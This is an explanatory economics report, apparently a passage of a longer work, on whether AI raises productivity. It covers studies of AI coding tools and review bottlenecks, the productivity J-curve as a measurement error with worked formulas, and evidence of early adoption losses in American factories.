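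The 1.46 figure includes the effect of these changes in review. In Fernhill's terms, the company was moving towards the cell with both a new tool and a new workflow, so the study doesn't show what the tools would have achieved if every pull request had still needed a human reviewer.

A comparison of old and new code fits the definition of complementarity more closely. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an estimate that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. AI seems to have been more valuable in newer code, but the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and developers may have chosen different kinds of work there.

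It is less clear how much of the gain came from learning. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising as the developer used it more. The continued rise suggests learning, but better AI models arrived in the same months, and He et al. could not separate the two effects.

### How much of the extra code reached users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. It used the earlier year because many people who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

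The tools came in three generations: code completion, which suggests code as the programmer types; supervised agents, which write and edit code while the programmer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on tasks alone. The table gives the percentage increase each generation added, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage of production | Code completion | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
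|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not measured |

Adding across the rows gives the study's main result, a rise of about 180% in commits and about 30% in releases. These totals don't cover quite the same tools, because the autonomous agents could not publish releases themselves. Without the agents, commits still rose by about 145%, far more than releases. The release figure also excludes most of the sample, because it leaves out developers who had released nothing in the weeks before adopting the tools, including any whose first release came with the help of AI.

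Developers may also adopt new tools just as they are about to get busy. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found that their commits were still about 23% higher months later. Docker itself may have caused some of that increase, but even if all of it reflected busy developers, it would explain only a small part of the 109% increase for supervised agents.

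Their explanation for the shrinking gains is that each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage supplies A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of:

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage's output responds to a small increase in what it receives. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily that material can replace human effort. A σ below 1 means the two are complements. The values chosen to best fit the results for code completion were about 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ, which makes ρ equal to −3.

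With these values, doubling the supply of code raises the next stage's output by 43%, since (0.75 × 2⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3) is about 1.43. As the supply grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and the increase approaches 59%. Each later stage shrinks the percentage gain in the same way, so after all five steps from lines of code to releases, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%.

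This limit applies only if people keep spending the same effort on each stage, but they can write less code and review more. AI can also help with the later stages. Supervised agents raised commits and pull requests by much more than the formula predicts from their effect on lines of code. So the bottleneck can move as AI takes on more of the process.

The study also suggests that better models mattered more than practice. Among the first people to adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gain declined at first and then levelled off. It rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025.

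### Missing complements or low-value code

A bottleneck in human review and testing could explain why there is more code without many more releases. The same pattern could also appear if AI mostly helped people write code that was never worth releasing. The estimate of σ can't show which explanation is right, because it was calculated by assuming that the bottleneck is what shrinks the gains.

App store data give some support to the second explanation. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But Demirer and colleagues found that the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them among so many others. The researchers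 say their data cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

The company that He and colleagues studied provides better evidence of a missing complement, because the strain on reviewers was visible. Pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

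This doesn't show that the extra code was valuable. Pull requests that fixed bugs rose faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or ones AI had introduced. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But some faults take longer to appear, and nobody measured whether customers got a better product.

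The two studies make a good case that human review limits how much AI-written code becomes finished software. They don't show how much the finished software would be worth if that limit disappeared. To find out, researchers would need to give the same AI tools to similar teams, let only some of them redesign how they review and release code, and compare what customers would pay for each group's software.

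## The productivity J-curve as a measurement error

Redesigning work takes time and money, and much of what firms get for it never appears in the statistics. Brynjolfsson and colleagues showed that, as a result, official figures tend to understate growth in total factor productivity (TFP) when firms start investing heavily in a general-purpose technology, and overstate it later, when the investment pays off. They called this pattern the productivity J-curve because, on a graph, measured growth minus true growth dips below zero and then climbs above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

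The name "J-curve" comes from international trade. When a country's currency loses value, its imports immediately cost more, so its trade balance tends to get worse at first and then improve as people change what they buy.

The productivity J-curve is a measurement error, and it can occur even if no firm loses output by adopting the technology. Firms may also go through an adoption dip, a real loss of performance, but showing this requires separate evidence.

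### How statisticians miss the same asset twice

When ten staff at Marlow Claims spend year 3 building procedures, statisticians count their hours as an input but not the procedures as an output. In year 4, the procedures help Marlow close many more claims. Statisticians count the extra claims as output but not the procedures as an input, so the staff seem to have become more productive on their own.

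The table values the procedures at 200 claims a week, as before, and assumes that renting them in year 4 would cost Marlow as much as five more employees. It ignores other inputs, such as software licences.

| Year | Measured output per measured input | True output per true input |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 ÷ 100 = 20.0 | 2,000 ÷ 100 = 20.0 |
| 3 | 1,900 ÷ 100 = 19.0 | 2,100 ÷ 100 = 21.0 |
| 4 | 2,600 ÷ 100 = 26.0 | 2,600 ÷ 105 = 24.8 |

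Marlow's measured productivity falls by 5% in year 3 and then rises by 37% in year 4, while its true productivity rises by 5% and then by 18%. Marlow has improved a lot on either measure, but the official figure has the wrong sign in year 3 and is about twice the true gain in year 4.

Sometimes the two omissions cancel out. If Marlow used its new procedures only to help write procedures for another department, statisticians would miss both the input and the output, and measured productivity in the rest of the firm would not change.

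### The formula

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described the basic idea in 2017, in a paper on AI and the productivity paradox. They wrote the error as the difference between two quantities. Call the assets that statisticians miss hidden capital, and the yearly spending that creates them hidden investment. Then measured TFP growth minus true TFP growth equals:

(hidden capital's share of output × growth of hidden capital) − (hidden investment's share of output × growth of hidden investment)

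When a technology is new, firms have little hidden capital but are quickly building more. The hidden investment missing from measured output then has a larger effect than the hidden capital missing from measured inputs, so the figures understate productivity growth. Once firms have built up a large stock and are adding to it more slowly, the missing inputs have the larger effect and the figures overstate growth.

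Nobody can observe these quantities directly, so in the 2018 first draft of *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues rewrote the error in terms of data that statisticians record. They assumed that hidden investment stays in fixed proportion to visible spending on the technology, and that all kinds of capital grow at the same overall rate.

The derivation starts from ordinary growth accounting. Write H for hidden investment as a share of measured output. Two corrections are needed:

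- People who are building hidden assets can't produce measured output at the same time. Growth in hidden investment therefore reduces the growth of measured output by H × growth of investment.
- Statisticians usually take capital's share of income to be whatever is left after wages. But capital and labour together produce the hidden assets as well as the measured output, so capital's true share is larger by H. The growth of capital contributes H × growth of capital more than statisticians allow for.

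The first correction raises true TFP growth above the measured figure, and the second lowers it. Putting them together gives:

true − measured TFP growth = H × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

If each dollar of visible spending comes with a fixed amount of hidden investment, H is that amount times the visible spending's share of output. This gives the central formula:

**true − measured TFP growth = (intangible multiplier − 1) × (investment share of output) × (growth of investment − growth of capital)**

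- The intangible multiplier is the total value of the assets a firm gains for each dollar of measured spending on the technology. With a multiplier of 5, a firm that spends $1 on software also builds $4 of hidden assets, such as training and procedures. With a multiplier of 1 there are no hidden assets and no error.
- The investment share of output is measured spending on the technology divided by measured output.
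- The growth of investment is how fast that spending is growing.
- The growth of capital is how fast the economy's whole stock of capital is growing.

Suppose the multiplier is 5. At an early stage, firms spend 2% of output on the technology. That spending grows by 20% a year, while capital grows by 5%:

(5 − 1) × 0.02 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.012

Official figures understate TFP growth by 1.2 percentage points. Some years later, firms spend 4% of output on the technology, but the spending grows by only 2% a year, while capital grows by 8%:

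(5 − 1) × 0.04 × (0.02 − 0.08) = −0.0096

The figures now overstate TFP growth by 0.96 points. Firms still spend more on the technology every year, but that spending is growing more slowly than capital, which is enough to reverse the error.

The next table shows what statisticians would report if true TFP growth were 1% a year throughout.

| Stage | Investment share | Growth of investment | Growth of capital | True TFP growth | Measured TFP growth |
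|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2% | 20% | 5% | 1% | −0.2% |
| Later | 4% | 2% | 8% | 1% | 1.96% |
| Steady state | 4% | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

The official figures would show productivity falling slightly, then growing by almost 2% a year, and finally by 1% a year, even though efficiency would have grown at the same rate throughout.

Errors in measured growth add up to an error in the measured level of TFP. If statisticians understated annual growth by 1.2 percentage points for five years, the official level would end up about 6% too low. Overstating growth later would bring it back towards the true level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect the understatement and overstatement to balance in the very long run, after allowing for interest, provided the hidden assets earn what investors expected.

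They later refined the formula to measure productivity relative to all output, including hidden assets. True TFP growth then equals the sum of measured growth and the correction above, divided by 1 + H. If measured growth is 1%, the understatement in the early example falls from 1.2 to 1.04 percentage points, and the overstatement in the later example rises from 0.96 to 0.97. The simple version is close enough for most purposes.

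### Estimating the multiplier from share prices

Like Hitt and colleagues' study of computers, the method infers the value of a firm's hidden assets from what investors pay for the firm. For example, two firms might have identical buildings and machines, except that one also owns $2 million of computers. If investors value that firm at $10 million more than the other, each dollar of computers goes with five dollars of market value, so the multiplier is 5. The computers themselves account for $2 million of the difference, and the remaining $8 million is an estimate of the value of the procedures, training and other hidden assets that accompany them.

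Real firms differ in many ways, so researchers use regression, a statistical method that estimates how market value changes with each type of asset when the others stay the same. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied it to research and development, using about 268,000 yearly records of listed American firms from 1962 to 2017. Investors valued a dollar of total assets at almost exactly one dollar. Each dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with $2.16 to $2.84 of market value, depending on which other differences between firms the regression controlled for. Adding a measure of past spending on sales and administration, which also builds up an organisation, lowered the range to $1.51 to $1.95.

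If a regression leaves out something that affects the result, the estimated effect of a related variable can include the effect of what was left out. Researchers usually try to prevent this, but here they want the estimated effect of research spending to include the effect of the hidden assets that come with it. This approach misses any hidden assets that don't accompany measured spending, such as improvements a firm makes without buying anything.

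The method also relies on investors valuing firms correctly. Suppose the true multiplier is 5, but investors are so excited about a technology that they pay as if it were 9. The estimate of hidden investment doubles, and the correction in the early example rises from 1.2 points to 2.4. Monopoly profits could have a similar effect, since investors pay for those too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rule out such profits by assuming perfect competition.

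If the technology is overrated, high share prices can make the corrected productivity estimate less accurate than the low official figure. Firms may spend heavily on reorganising around a tool that never works well, while investors expect it to succeed. Researchers could then infer from share prices that the firms own valuable hidden assets, count the wasted effort as investment, and overestimate productivity. They might not discover the mistake until the expected profits failed to appear.

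A multiplier above 1 can also reflect adjustment costs, the output a firm gives up while it installs new equipment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat these costs as a kind of intangible asset, because a competitor would have to bear them too to reach the same position. This is reasonable when the disruption leaves the firm with something useful, but it means the multiplier doesn't cleanly separate building an asset from losing output.

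The multiplier may also change. Suppose measured spending on a technology stays at 2% of output, but each dollar now comes with $4.50 of hidden investment rather than $4. Hidden investment rises from 8% to 9% of measured output, which by itself raises true output by nearly 1%. A researcher who assumed a constant multiplier would miss this increase. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' yearly estimates for research varied substantially, either because the hidden assets changed or because investors valued the same assets differently.

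They also suggest that the multiplier could help identify general-purpose technologies, as an alternative to the patent-based test that electricity failed. A new technology wouldn't qualify, at least at that time, if investment in it brought no significant hidden assets. But an overpriced technology could also have a high multiplier, so a high multiplier is weaker evidence that a technology qualifies than a low one is that it doesn't.

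### Research, hardware and software

Even the largest hidden assets may distort measured TFP only slightly. In their revised estimates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that research and development came with substantial hidden assets, but correcting for them lowered the level of TFP at the end of 2017 by only 1.6%. American firms had invested in research at a fairly steady rate for decades, so the output that statisticians missed each year was about as large as the input they missed.

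The researchers had no comparable firm-level data for computers and software, so they based their multiplier on earlier work. They chose 10, slightly below the roughly $12 of market value that Hitt and colleagues had found for each dollar of computer capital. They also tried 5, 3 and 2.

| Type of investment | Adjusted TFP compared with the official level | Error in official growth at the end of the period |
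|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 1.6% lower (end of 2017) | close to zero |
| Computer hardware | 3.2% higher (end of 2016) | overstated by about 0.3 points |
| Software | 12.4% higher (start of 2017) | understated by about 0.3 points |

Hardware seems to have been in the harvest phase. Firms' spending on it slowed after the 1990s boom, so official figures overstated TFP growth in parts of the following two decades, and the gap between adjusted and official TFP levels stopped widening.

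Software had a much deeper curve. Spending on it grew faster than other investment for most of the period, and in the late 1990s the official figures understated TFP growth by as much as 1.25 percentage points a year. That error had almost disappeared by 2010 and then grew again. The official accounts already count software itself as capital, so the error comes from leaving out the training, reorganisation and other hidden assets that came with it. Syverson, who presented the results of Brynjolfsson and colleagues in 2022, said the first half of software's curve might be over too, though this was less clear than for hardware.

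Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that, taking research, hardware and software together, true TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017. In the article published in 2021, they again give 15.9% for 2017 but attribute it to hardware and software. Their first draft had higher figures, 15.9% for 2004 and 22% for 2017, so people who quote 15.9% may mean different years depending on which version they read.

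These percentages depend heavily on the borrowed multiplier. Under the simple formula, using 5 instead of 10 would cut the corrections for hardware and software by more than half, and using 2 would cut them to a ninth. A multiplier of 10 may also be too high, because the $12 figure for hardware partly reflected software. Applying it to both hardware and software may count some of the same assets twice.

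In *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026) applied the method to listed firms in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States from 2006 to 2020. They found that official figures understated American TFP growth by up to 1.4 points because of software, and by up to 1.6 points once they added research and organisational capital. The errors in the other four countries were much smaller. They suggest that European and Japanese firms used software made by American companies and were more reluctant to pay for large changes in how they worked.

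If Bounfour and colleagues are right, countries with access to much the same technology can build very different amounts of hidden capital. But their data were rough, because they estimated each firm's software by multiplying its total assets by the typical share of software in its industry. When a country's multiplier came out too low or too uncertain to use, they replaced it with the estimate for all five countries combined. They considered the low values anomalies, but discarding them favours the conclusion that hidden assets exist. High American share prices could also make American firms appear to own more hidden capital than they did.

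For the United States, Bounfour and colleagues' peak of 1.4 points for software is more than four times the understatement that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated for the end of 2016. A peak isn't strictly comparable with a figure for one date, but the gap suggests that economists know the direction of the error better than its size.

### Why the J-curve doesn't explain the slowdown after 2004

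American productivity growth slowed again after about 2004. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether this was only a measurement error caused by firms' heavy investment in software, and found that the slowdown was larger after their correction.

| Average TFP growth per year | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures | 1.63% | 0.40% | 1.23 points |
| Adjusted for hidden assets | 2.20% | 0.71% | 1.49 points |

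The official figures understated growth by 0.57 percentage points a year before the slowdown and by 0.31 points after it, so correcting them makes the slowdown larger. Mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if the understatement had increased from around 2004, because a constant error, however large, can't make growth appear to fall.

This result depends on the multiplier being constant. If each dollar spent on technology came with more hidden investment after 2004 than before, the error in the later period would be larger and might explain some of the slowdown. The researchers had no direct evidence of such an increase.

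If TFP had continued to grow at its earlier rate, American GDP at the end of 2017 would have been about $3.5 trillion higher. The researchers estimated that hidden assets were worth trillions of dollars, but firms had built many of them before 2004, so their value can't simply be subtracted from the GDP shortfall.

### How much hidden AI investment there might be

In the 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked how much hidden investment in AI would explain a slowdown in GDP growth. American GDP grew by 2.72% a year from 2000 to 2007 and by 2.17% a year from 2010 to 2017. The difference of 0.55 percentage points was worth about $107 billion in 2017. Companies' measured investment in AI was between $26 billion and $39 billion in 2016. Explaining the whole difference would require between $2.70 and $4.10 of hidden investment for every dollar of measured investment.

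The researchers thought this was plausible because the ratio for computers seemed to be higher. But the calculation gives only the amount of hidden investment that would be needed, and is not evidence that firms made it. The researchers also thought that AI investment before 2017 had been too small to explain much of the slowdown in those years.

Even if the ratio is plausible for a single year, the calculation also can't account for a slowdown that lasted most of a decade. Under the central formula, a steady $107 billion of hidden investment a year would make official GDP 0.55% too low every year, but its growth rate would be correct after the first year. To reduce measured growth by 0.55 percentage points every year, hidden investment would have to rise by about another $107 billion annually, reaching nearly 4% of GDP after seven years.

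Syverson gave a more recent example for Australia when he presented the work of Brynjolfsson and colleagues in 2022. Australian organisations were expected to invest $1.9 billion in AI that year, growing by 24% a year. If each dollar came with $5 of hidden investment, true GDP would be about 0.4% higher than the official figure. Growth would be understated by less. If capital grew by 3% a year, the formula would give 0.4% × (24% − 3%), or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

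AI investment has grown enormously since then, so its effect on the statistics could now be much larger. But we can't calculate that effect by applying a multiplier estimated from computers in the 1990s to today's spending. Much of the money goes into data centres, which rent computing power to other firms. A data centre's owner may need few new procedures, while its customers have to redesign their work and may own no chips. An estimate based on either firm's share price could miss the connection between investment in chips and investment in redesigning work.

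### When the error disappears, and what it leaves unexplained

Hidden investment can't make official growth figures too low forever. In the early example, spending on the technology grew by 20% a year. If that continued for ten years while output grew by 3% a year, measured spending would rise from 2% of output to about 9%, and hidden investment would reach about 37% of measured output. Long before that, growth in the capital stock would start to catch up with growth in spending, or firms would run out of useful things to build.

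In a steady state, where investment and capital grow at the same rate, the simple formula gives no measurement error, even if firms still own a lot of hidden capital. The refined formula still gives a small one. If hidden investment is 8% of measured output and measured TFP growth is 1%, official figures would overstate growth by about 0.07 percentage points. Someone who blames hidden investment for decades of weak productivity growth therefore has to explain why that investment keeps growing faster than the rest of the capital stock.

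The J-curve explains how productivity statistics can mislead, and doesn't predict that true productivity will jump. In the table where true TFP grew by 1% a year throughout, measured growth rose by more than two percentage points between the early and later stages. Official productivity figures can therefore improve suddenly because of earlier investment that statisticians missed, even when the economy's efficiency has not suddenly improved.

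The surge in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s was probably mostly real, though hidden assets may have made it look somewhat larger than it was. TFP grew by 5.3% a year in that decade, according to David and Wright. For this kind of error to explain half of that growth, hidden investment worth 10% of output would have had to shrink by about 25% a year relative to capital. At that rate, less than half of it would have been left after three years, so the error would have shrunk too.

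Even when the productivity figures exaggerate a gain, customers may notice a real change. In year 3, some of Marlow's work goes into procedures that don't help its customers yet. In year 4, Marlow closes 2,600 claims a week, and claimants get their money sooner. An economy could shift in the same way from building hidden assets to producing goods and services that people can buy. People might experience this as a sudden improvement even if total output, including the hidden assets, had grown smoothly.

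## Real losses in firms that adopt AI

Some firms that adopt a new technology go through an adoption dip, which means they actually get worse at their work for a while and don't just look less productive in the statistics.

Marlow Claims had no real loss in year 3. With its new procedures counted, its true output rose from 2,000 to 2,100 claims a week. Suppose the AI had also kept sending claims to the wrong department, and the ninety remaining staff had closed only 1,600 claims a week. Even with the procedures counted, true output would have fallen to 1,800, a real loss of 10%.

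An outsider can't see the value of a firm's new procedures, but can look for signs of disruption. Half-finished products piling up between machines are fairly good evidence of a real loss, because training staff doesn't by itself leave work unfinished. A factory giving up practices that used to work is also a bad sign. Falling profits are weaker evidence, because accountants treat most training and reorganisation as a cost in the year it happens, so profits fall at first even if the firm is building something valuable.

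### What factories reported about AI

The most detailed study of the dip is *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included Erik Brynjolfsson, who had also worked on the measurement J-curve, helped the US Census Bureau write questions about AI for a compulsory survey of factories in 2021. They analysed about 28,500 of the replies, mostly from plant managers. They also used a second dataset that follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and records their growth until 2021.

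The 2021 survey defined AI as a machine-based system that learns about its environment and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards a goal that people set. Typical examples were cameras that spot faulty products, self-driving carts, and software that predicts when a machine will break down. A separate question covered predictive analytics, meaning ordinary statistical forecasting, which 65% of factories used.

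*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% of factories used any AI in 2021. Larger factories used more of it, as did those that already had cloud computing and monitored production closely.

To compare factories, the researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use. They report the effects of a one standard deviation increase in this index. Standard deviation is the usual measure of how much values vary.

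### How large the early loss was

The estimated effect depends heavily on which factories or firms the researchers compared.

| Comparison | Difference for one standard deviation more AI |
|---|---|
| Factories in 2021, ignoring their size | value added 10% higher |
| Factories in 2021 with similar size, equipment, management and staff | TFP 1.3% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | TFP 1.9% lower |
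| Factories that adopted AI because expertise was not a barrier | TFP 44% lower |

The first result reflects factory size, since big factories both produce more and use more AI. The second removes the effect of size but may not account for other differences between factories. The third compares each firm with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as good management. This comparison assumes that hardly any firm used AI in 2012.

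In the 2026 paper, a factory's earlier productivity did not predict its use of AI. This is some evidence against the possibility that firms turned to AI because they were already in trouble.

The last estimate relies on an instrumental variable, something that affects AI use but should affect productivity in no other way. McElheran and colleagues used managers' answers about what had held back AI. Factories whose managers did not name a lack of AI expertise scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index, and their labour productivity was about 6% lower. If expertise affects productivity only through AI, that small difference in AI use must explain the whole gap. Dividing the gap, measured in logarithms, by the difference in AI use gives the effect of a full standard deviation:

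−0.0639 ÷ 0.0827 = −0.77

A change of −0.77 on a logarithmic scale is a 54% fall in labour productivity. The same method gives −0.587 for TFP, a 44% fall.

The division multiplies both the original gap and any error in it by twelve. Only about 12% of managers named a lack of expertise. Many of the others blamed the cost or saw no use for AI, so they may have lacked expertise too. A manager who knows that her factory lacks expertise may have looked into AI more carefully, and may run a better factory in other ways. If so, the 6% gap could exist even if AI did no harm.

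The researchers tested their assumption on two groups in which managers' answers about expertise did not predict AI use: workshops that make small custom orders and firms with a single factory. The answers did not clearly predict productivity there either, as we would expect if AI caused the gap elsewhere. But both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gap of 6%.

Even if the method works, the 44% loss applies only to factories that would not have adopted AI if expertise had been a barrier. These factories make up about 3% of the sample and were less likely than average to keep their information in digital form. The researchers found no significant loss when they used a different instrument, managers' reports that AI was widely used at their factory.

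The losses of 1 to 2% are therefore probably a better guide to the typical adopter. These estimates may be somewhat too small, because errors in measuring AI use tend to push them towards zero.

Some accounts of the study give a loss of 60 percentage points instead. McElheran and colleagues reported that figure in their April 2025 draft after making a mistake in converting the −0.587 from logarithms to percentages. They had corrected it to 44% by their July draft, but MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* repeats the earlier figure.

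The researchers also became more cautious about cause and effect. In the April abstract they claimed "causal evidence" of a J-curve, but in July they wrote that they were not trying to produce definitive causal estimates. The December version keeps that caveat and the 44% figure, although its conclusion still states that early AI adoption "robustly causes" short-run losses.

### Unfinished stock, robots and jobs

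McElheran and colleagues attribute the early losses mainly to disrupted production rather than to assets missing from the accounts. Using the same instrumental variable, they estimate that one standard deviation more AI added $2.9 million to the change in a factory's stock of unfinished goods, compared with an average change of $0.4 million.

Many American factories deliberately keep little unfinished stock, so that problems show up quickly. A rise in that stock suggests either that the stages of production had stopped keeping pace with each other, or that managers wanted a reserve in case the new system failed. An AI that controls a production line may also have to try settings that turn out worse than the old ones. All of these are real losses, though a factory may learn something useful from them.

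Factories that used more AI also had about 50% more industrial robots. Robots already appear as capital in the accounts, so they are not hidden assets. If a factory buys robots before it learns to use them well, its inputs rise before its output does, causing a real fall in TFP.

The same method gives a loss of about $11 million in profit, as much as the average factory earned, and a fall of about 43% in employment. A moderate increase in AI use seems unlikely to cut a factory's workforce nearly in half. The twelvefold multiplication affects all these figures, so their direction is more credible than their size. Parts shortages in 2021 could also have left products unfinished, but they would explain the result only if they were worse at factories that used more AI.

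### How much firms gained later

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. Firms whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in labour productivity, in total over the four years.

The gain in labour productivity is less than a fifth of the 1.9% loss of TFP between 2012 and 2017. The two measures are not strictly comparable, and the gains may have grown after 2021, but the figures show at most the beginning of a recovery. The researchers did not know in which year each firm adopted AI, so they could not say how long the dip lasts or when a firm's gains exceed its losses.

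The later figures also leave out firms that did not survive until 2021. Suppose 100 adopters each produce 100 units, then ten close and the other ninety grow by 5%. A study of the survivors would show 5% growth, even though the group's total output fell from 10,000 to 9,450 units. The researchers accept that their estimates of later growth are less reliable than those of the early losses, and probably too favourable.

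Both surveys also predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. An office worker can start using a language model without stopping a production line, so the early disruption might be smaller today. But a firm that gives AI agents responsibility for a whole process would have to reorganize more of its work, and the surveys provide no evidence of how disruptive that would be.

### Why older firms lost more

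The effect of AI varied greatly with the firm's age. The table shows what the researchers' estimates imply for firms of three ages, again for one standard deviation more AI.

| Age of firm | Effect on TFP, 2012–2017 | Extra growth in labour productivity, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.8% higher | 0.8% |
| 25 years | 2.0% lower | 0.3% |
| 50 years | 4.0% lower | about zero |

Taken at face value, these figures show that young firms gained productivity in both periods, while the oldest firms lost it and had not begun to recover by 2021. Only firms of intermediate age had a dip followed by a gain. The J-curve in the averages may therefore come partly from combining firms that never had a dip with firms that had not yet recovered. The figures for each age are rough, however, because they come from a single curve fitted to all firms.

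One explanation is that older factories have more useful routines to lose. In 2013, Steven Levitt and colleagues described a car plant where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to improve production for everyone. Economists call such habits structured management practices, which include setting targets, tracking results and making sure people on the factory floor know both.

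McElheran and colleagues estimate that AI sharply reduced these practices in factories more than 25 years old, but not in younger ones. In the older factories, ordinary workers became less likely to review performance figures or to know the production targets. The decline is surprising because factories that monitored production closely were more likely to use AI in the first place. Managers may have handed the monitoring to the new system, or let go of the workers who had been doing it.

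To estimate how much the lost practices affected productivity, the researchers used a figure from a management experiment in Indian factories. They calculated that losing the practices would by itself lower TFP by 32%, compared with a total loss of 68% in older factories. In the July and December versions, they therefore attribute about half the loss to abandoned practices, up from a third in the April version.

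Both shares come from the same estimates, but the original seems fairer because percentage losses multiply rather than add. If abandoned practices cut productivity from 100 to 68, other causes must have cut it by a further 53%, to 32. The other causes therefore did more damage than the abandoned practices, which "about half" obscures. Replacing the Indian figure with one from American factories only changes the loss from abandoned practices from 32% to 29%. Both shares still depend on the instrumental variable.

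The size of the loss depended on a firm's plans as well as its age. Firms that put unusually strong emphasis on entering new markets lost about 1% of their productivity between 2012 and 2017, compared with 2.5% for firms with an average emphasis. An expanding firm can spread the cost of learning over more output. Cutting costs to compete on price did not have the same benefit.

Some of the gain may also appear outside the factory that adopts AI. The researchers estimate that factories were about 40% more productive if their firm used AI at its other sites, perhaps because lessons learned at one site helped the rest. The size of this estimate is again doubtful, but if the effect is positive, a loss at one factory overstates the loss to the whole firm.

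### A European study that found gains

Earlier studies disagreed about whether AI raises or lowers productivity in the short run. In a large study, *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank estimate that AI raised labour productivity in European firms by 4%. They found no significant effect on employment, and wages per employee were about 3% higher.

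The researchers used annual surveys of about 12,000 European and 800 American firms from 2019 to 2024. More productive firms may be more likely to adopt AI, which would skew a simple comparison of users with non-users. To address this, the researchers matched each European firm with five American firms in the same sector that were similar in size, investment, innovation, finance and management. They counted the European firm as an adopter if most of the five used AI.

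The 4% is therefore the difference between European firms whose American counterparts mostly used AI and those whose counterparts mostly did not, whether or not the European firms used it themselves. The researchers argue that American firms' choices do not depend on conditions in Europe. But the matching may also select European firms that are innovative and well managed, which could make them more productive even without AI. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from just above zero to about 8%.

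Several differences could explain why one study found a loss and the other a gain. The European survey covered services as well as manufacturing, and it counted big data analytics as AI. Many of its adopters may have been using the kind of forecasting software that the American survey treated separately from AI. Adding such software to an office is probably easier than rebuilding a production line around AI.

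The studies also measured productivity differently. Aldasoro and colleagues used sales per employee, which can rise simply because a firm buys more equipment, and they attribute the gain to workers having more capital. In the American factories, the ordinary comparison showed almost no link between AI and labour productivity. The researchers found a clear loss only when they accounted for the factories' capital.

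Finally, the European study combined firms that had just adopted AI with firms that had used it for years. Suppose a third of adopters are in their first year and 8% less productive than before, while the rest are past the dip and 10% more productive than before. The average is a 4% gain, even though every firm had a loss in its first year. To find out how common the dip is, researchers would need to know when firms started using AI and follow them from before that date, including those that later closed.

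The gains in Europe were concentrated in medium-sized and large firms, and larger in firms that also invested in software, data or training. This fits the idea that AI needs complementary investment, but it doesn't show whether those firms avoided a productivity dip or had already recovered from one.

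## Whether today's AI is in the dip, in the harvest phase or in neither

Generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) reached American firms in late 2022, but national productivity growth has not clearly accelerated since. The three main explanations resemble those for Solow's paradox: unmeasured investment, small effects, or too little use so far. Each leads us to expect something different.

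| Explanation | Firms that already use AI heavily | National productivity in the next few years |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden investment | Weak measured results while they redesign work, then strong ones | Growth speeds up, and official figures exaggerate the change |
| Small effects | Small gains, even after years of use and redesign | Little change |
| Too little use | Clear gains now | Growth rises gradually as firms use AI more |

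Real losses during adoption, like those McElheran and colleagues estimated for American factories, would look much like hidden investment in the early figures.

### Brynjolfsson's claim that the harvest has begun

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who developed the productivity J-curve, thinks the payoff has started. In a February 2026 *Financial Times* article, he wrote that "we are now transitioning out of this investment phase into a harvest phase". He put American productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double its average over the previous decade, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*.

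His evidence was that statisticians had lowered their estimate of job growth by about 403,000, while GDP seemed to have grown at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. If fewer workers than previously estimated had produced more, productivity must have risen.

Brynjolfsson also co-founded Workhelix, which helps businesses adopt AI. His numbers are worth checking because he has a financial interest in persuading businesses that AI pays.

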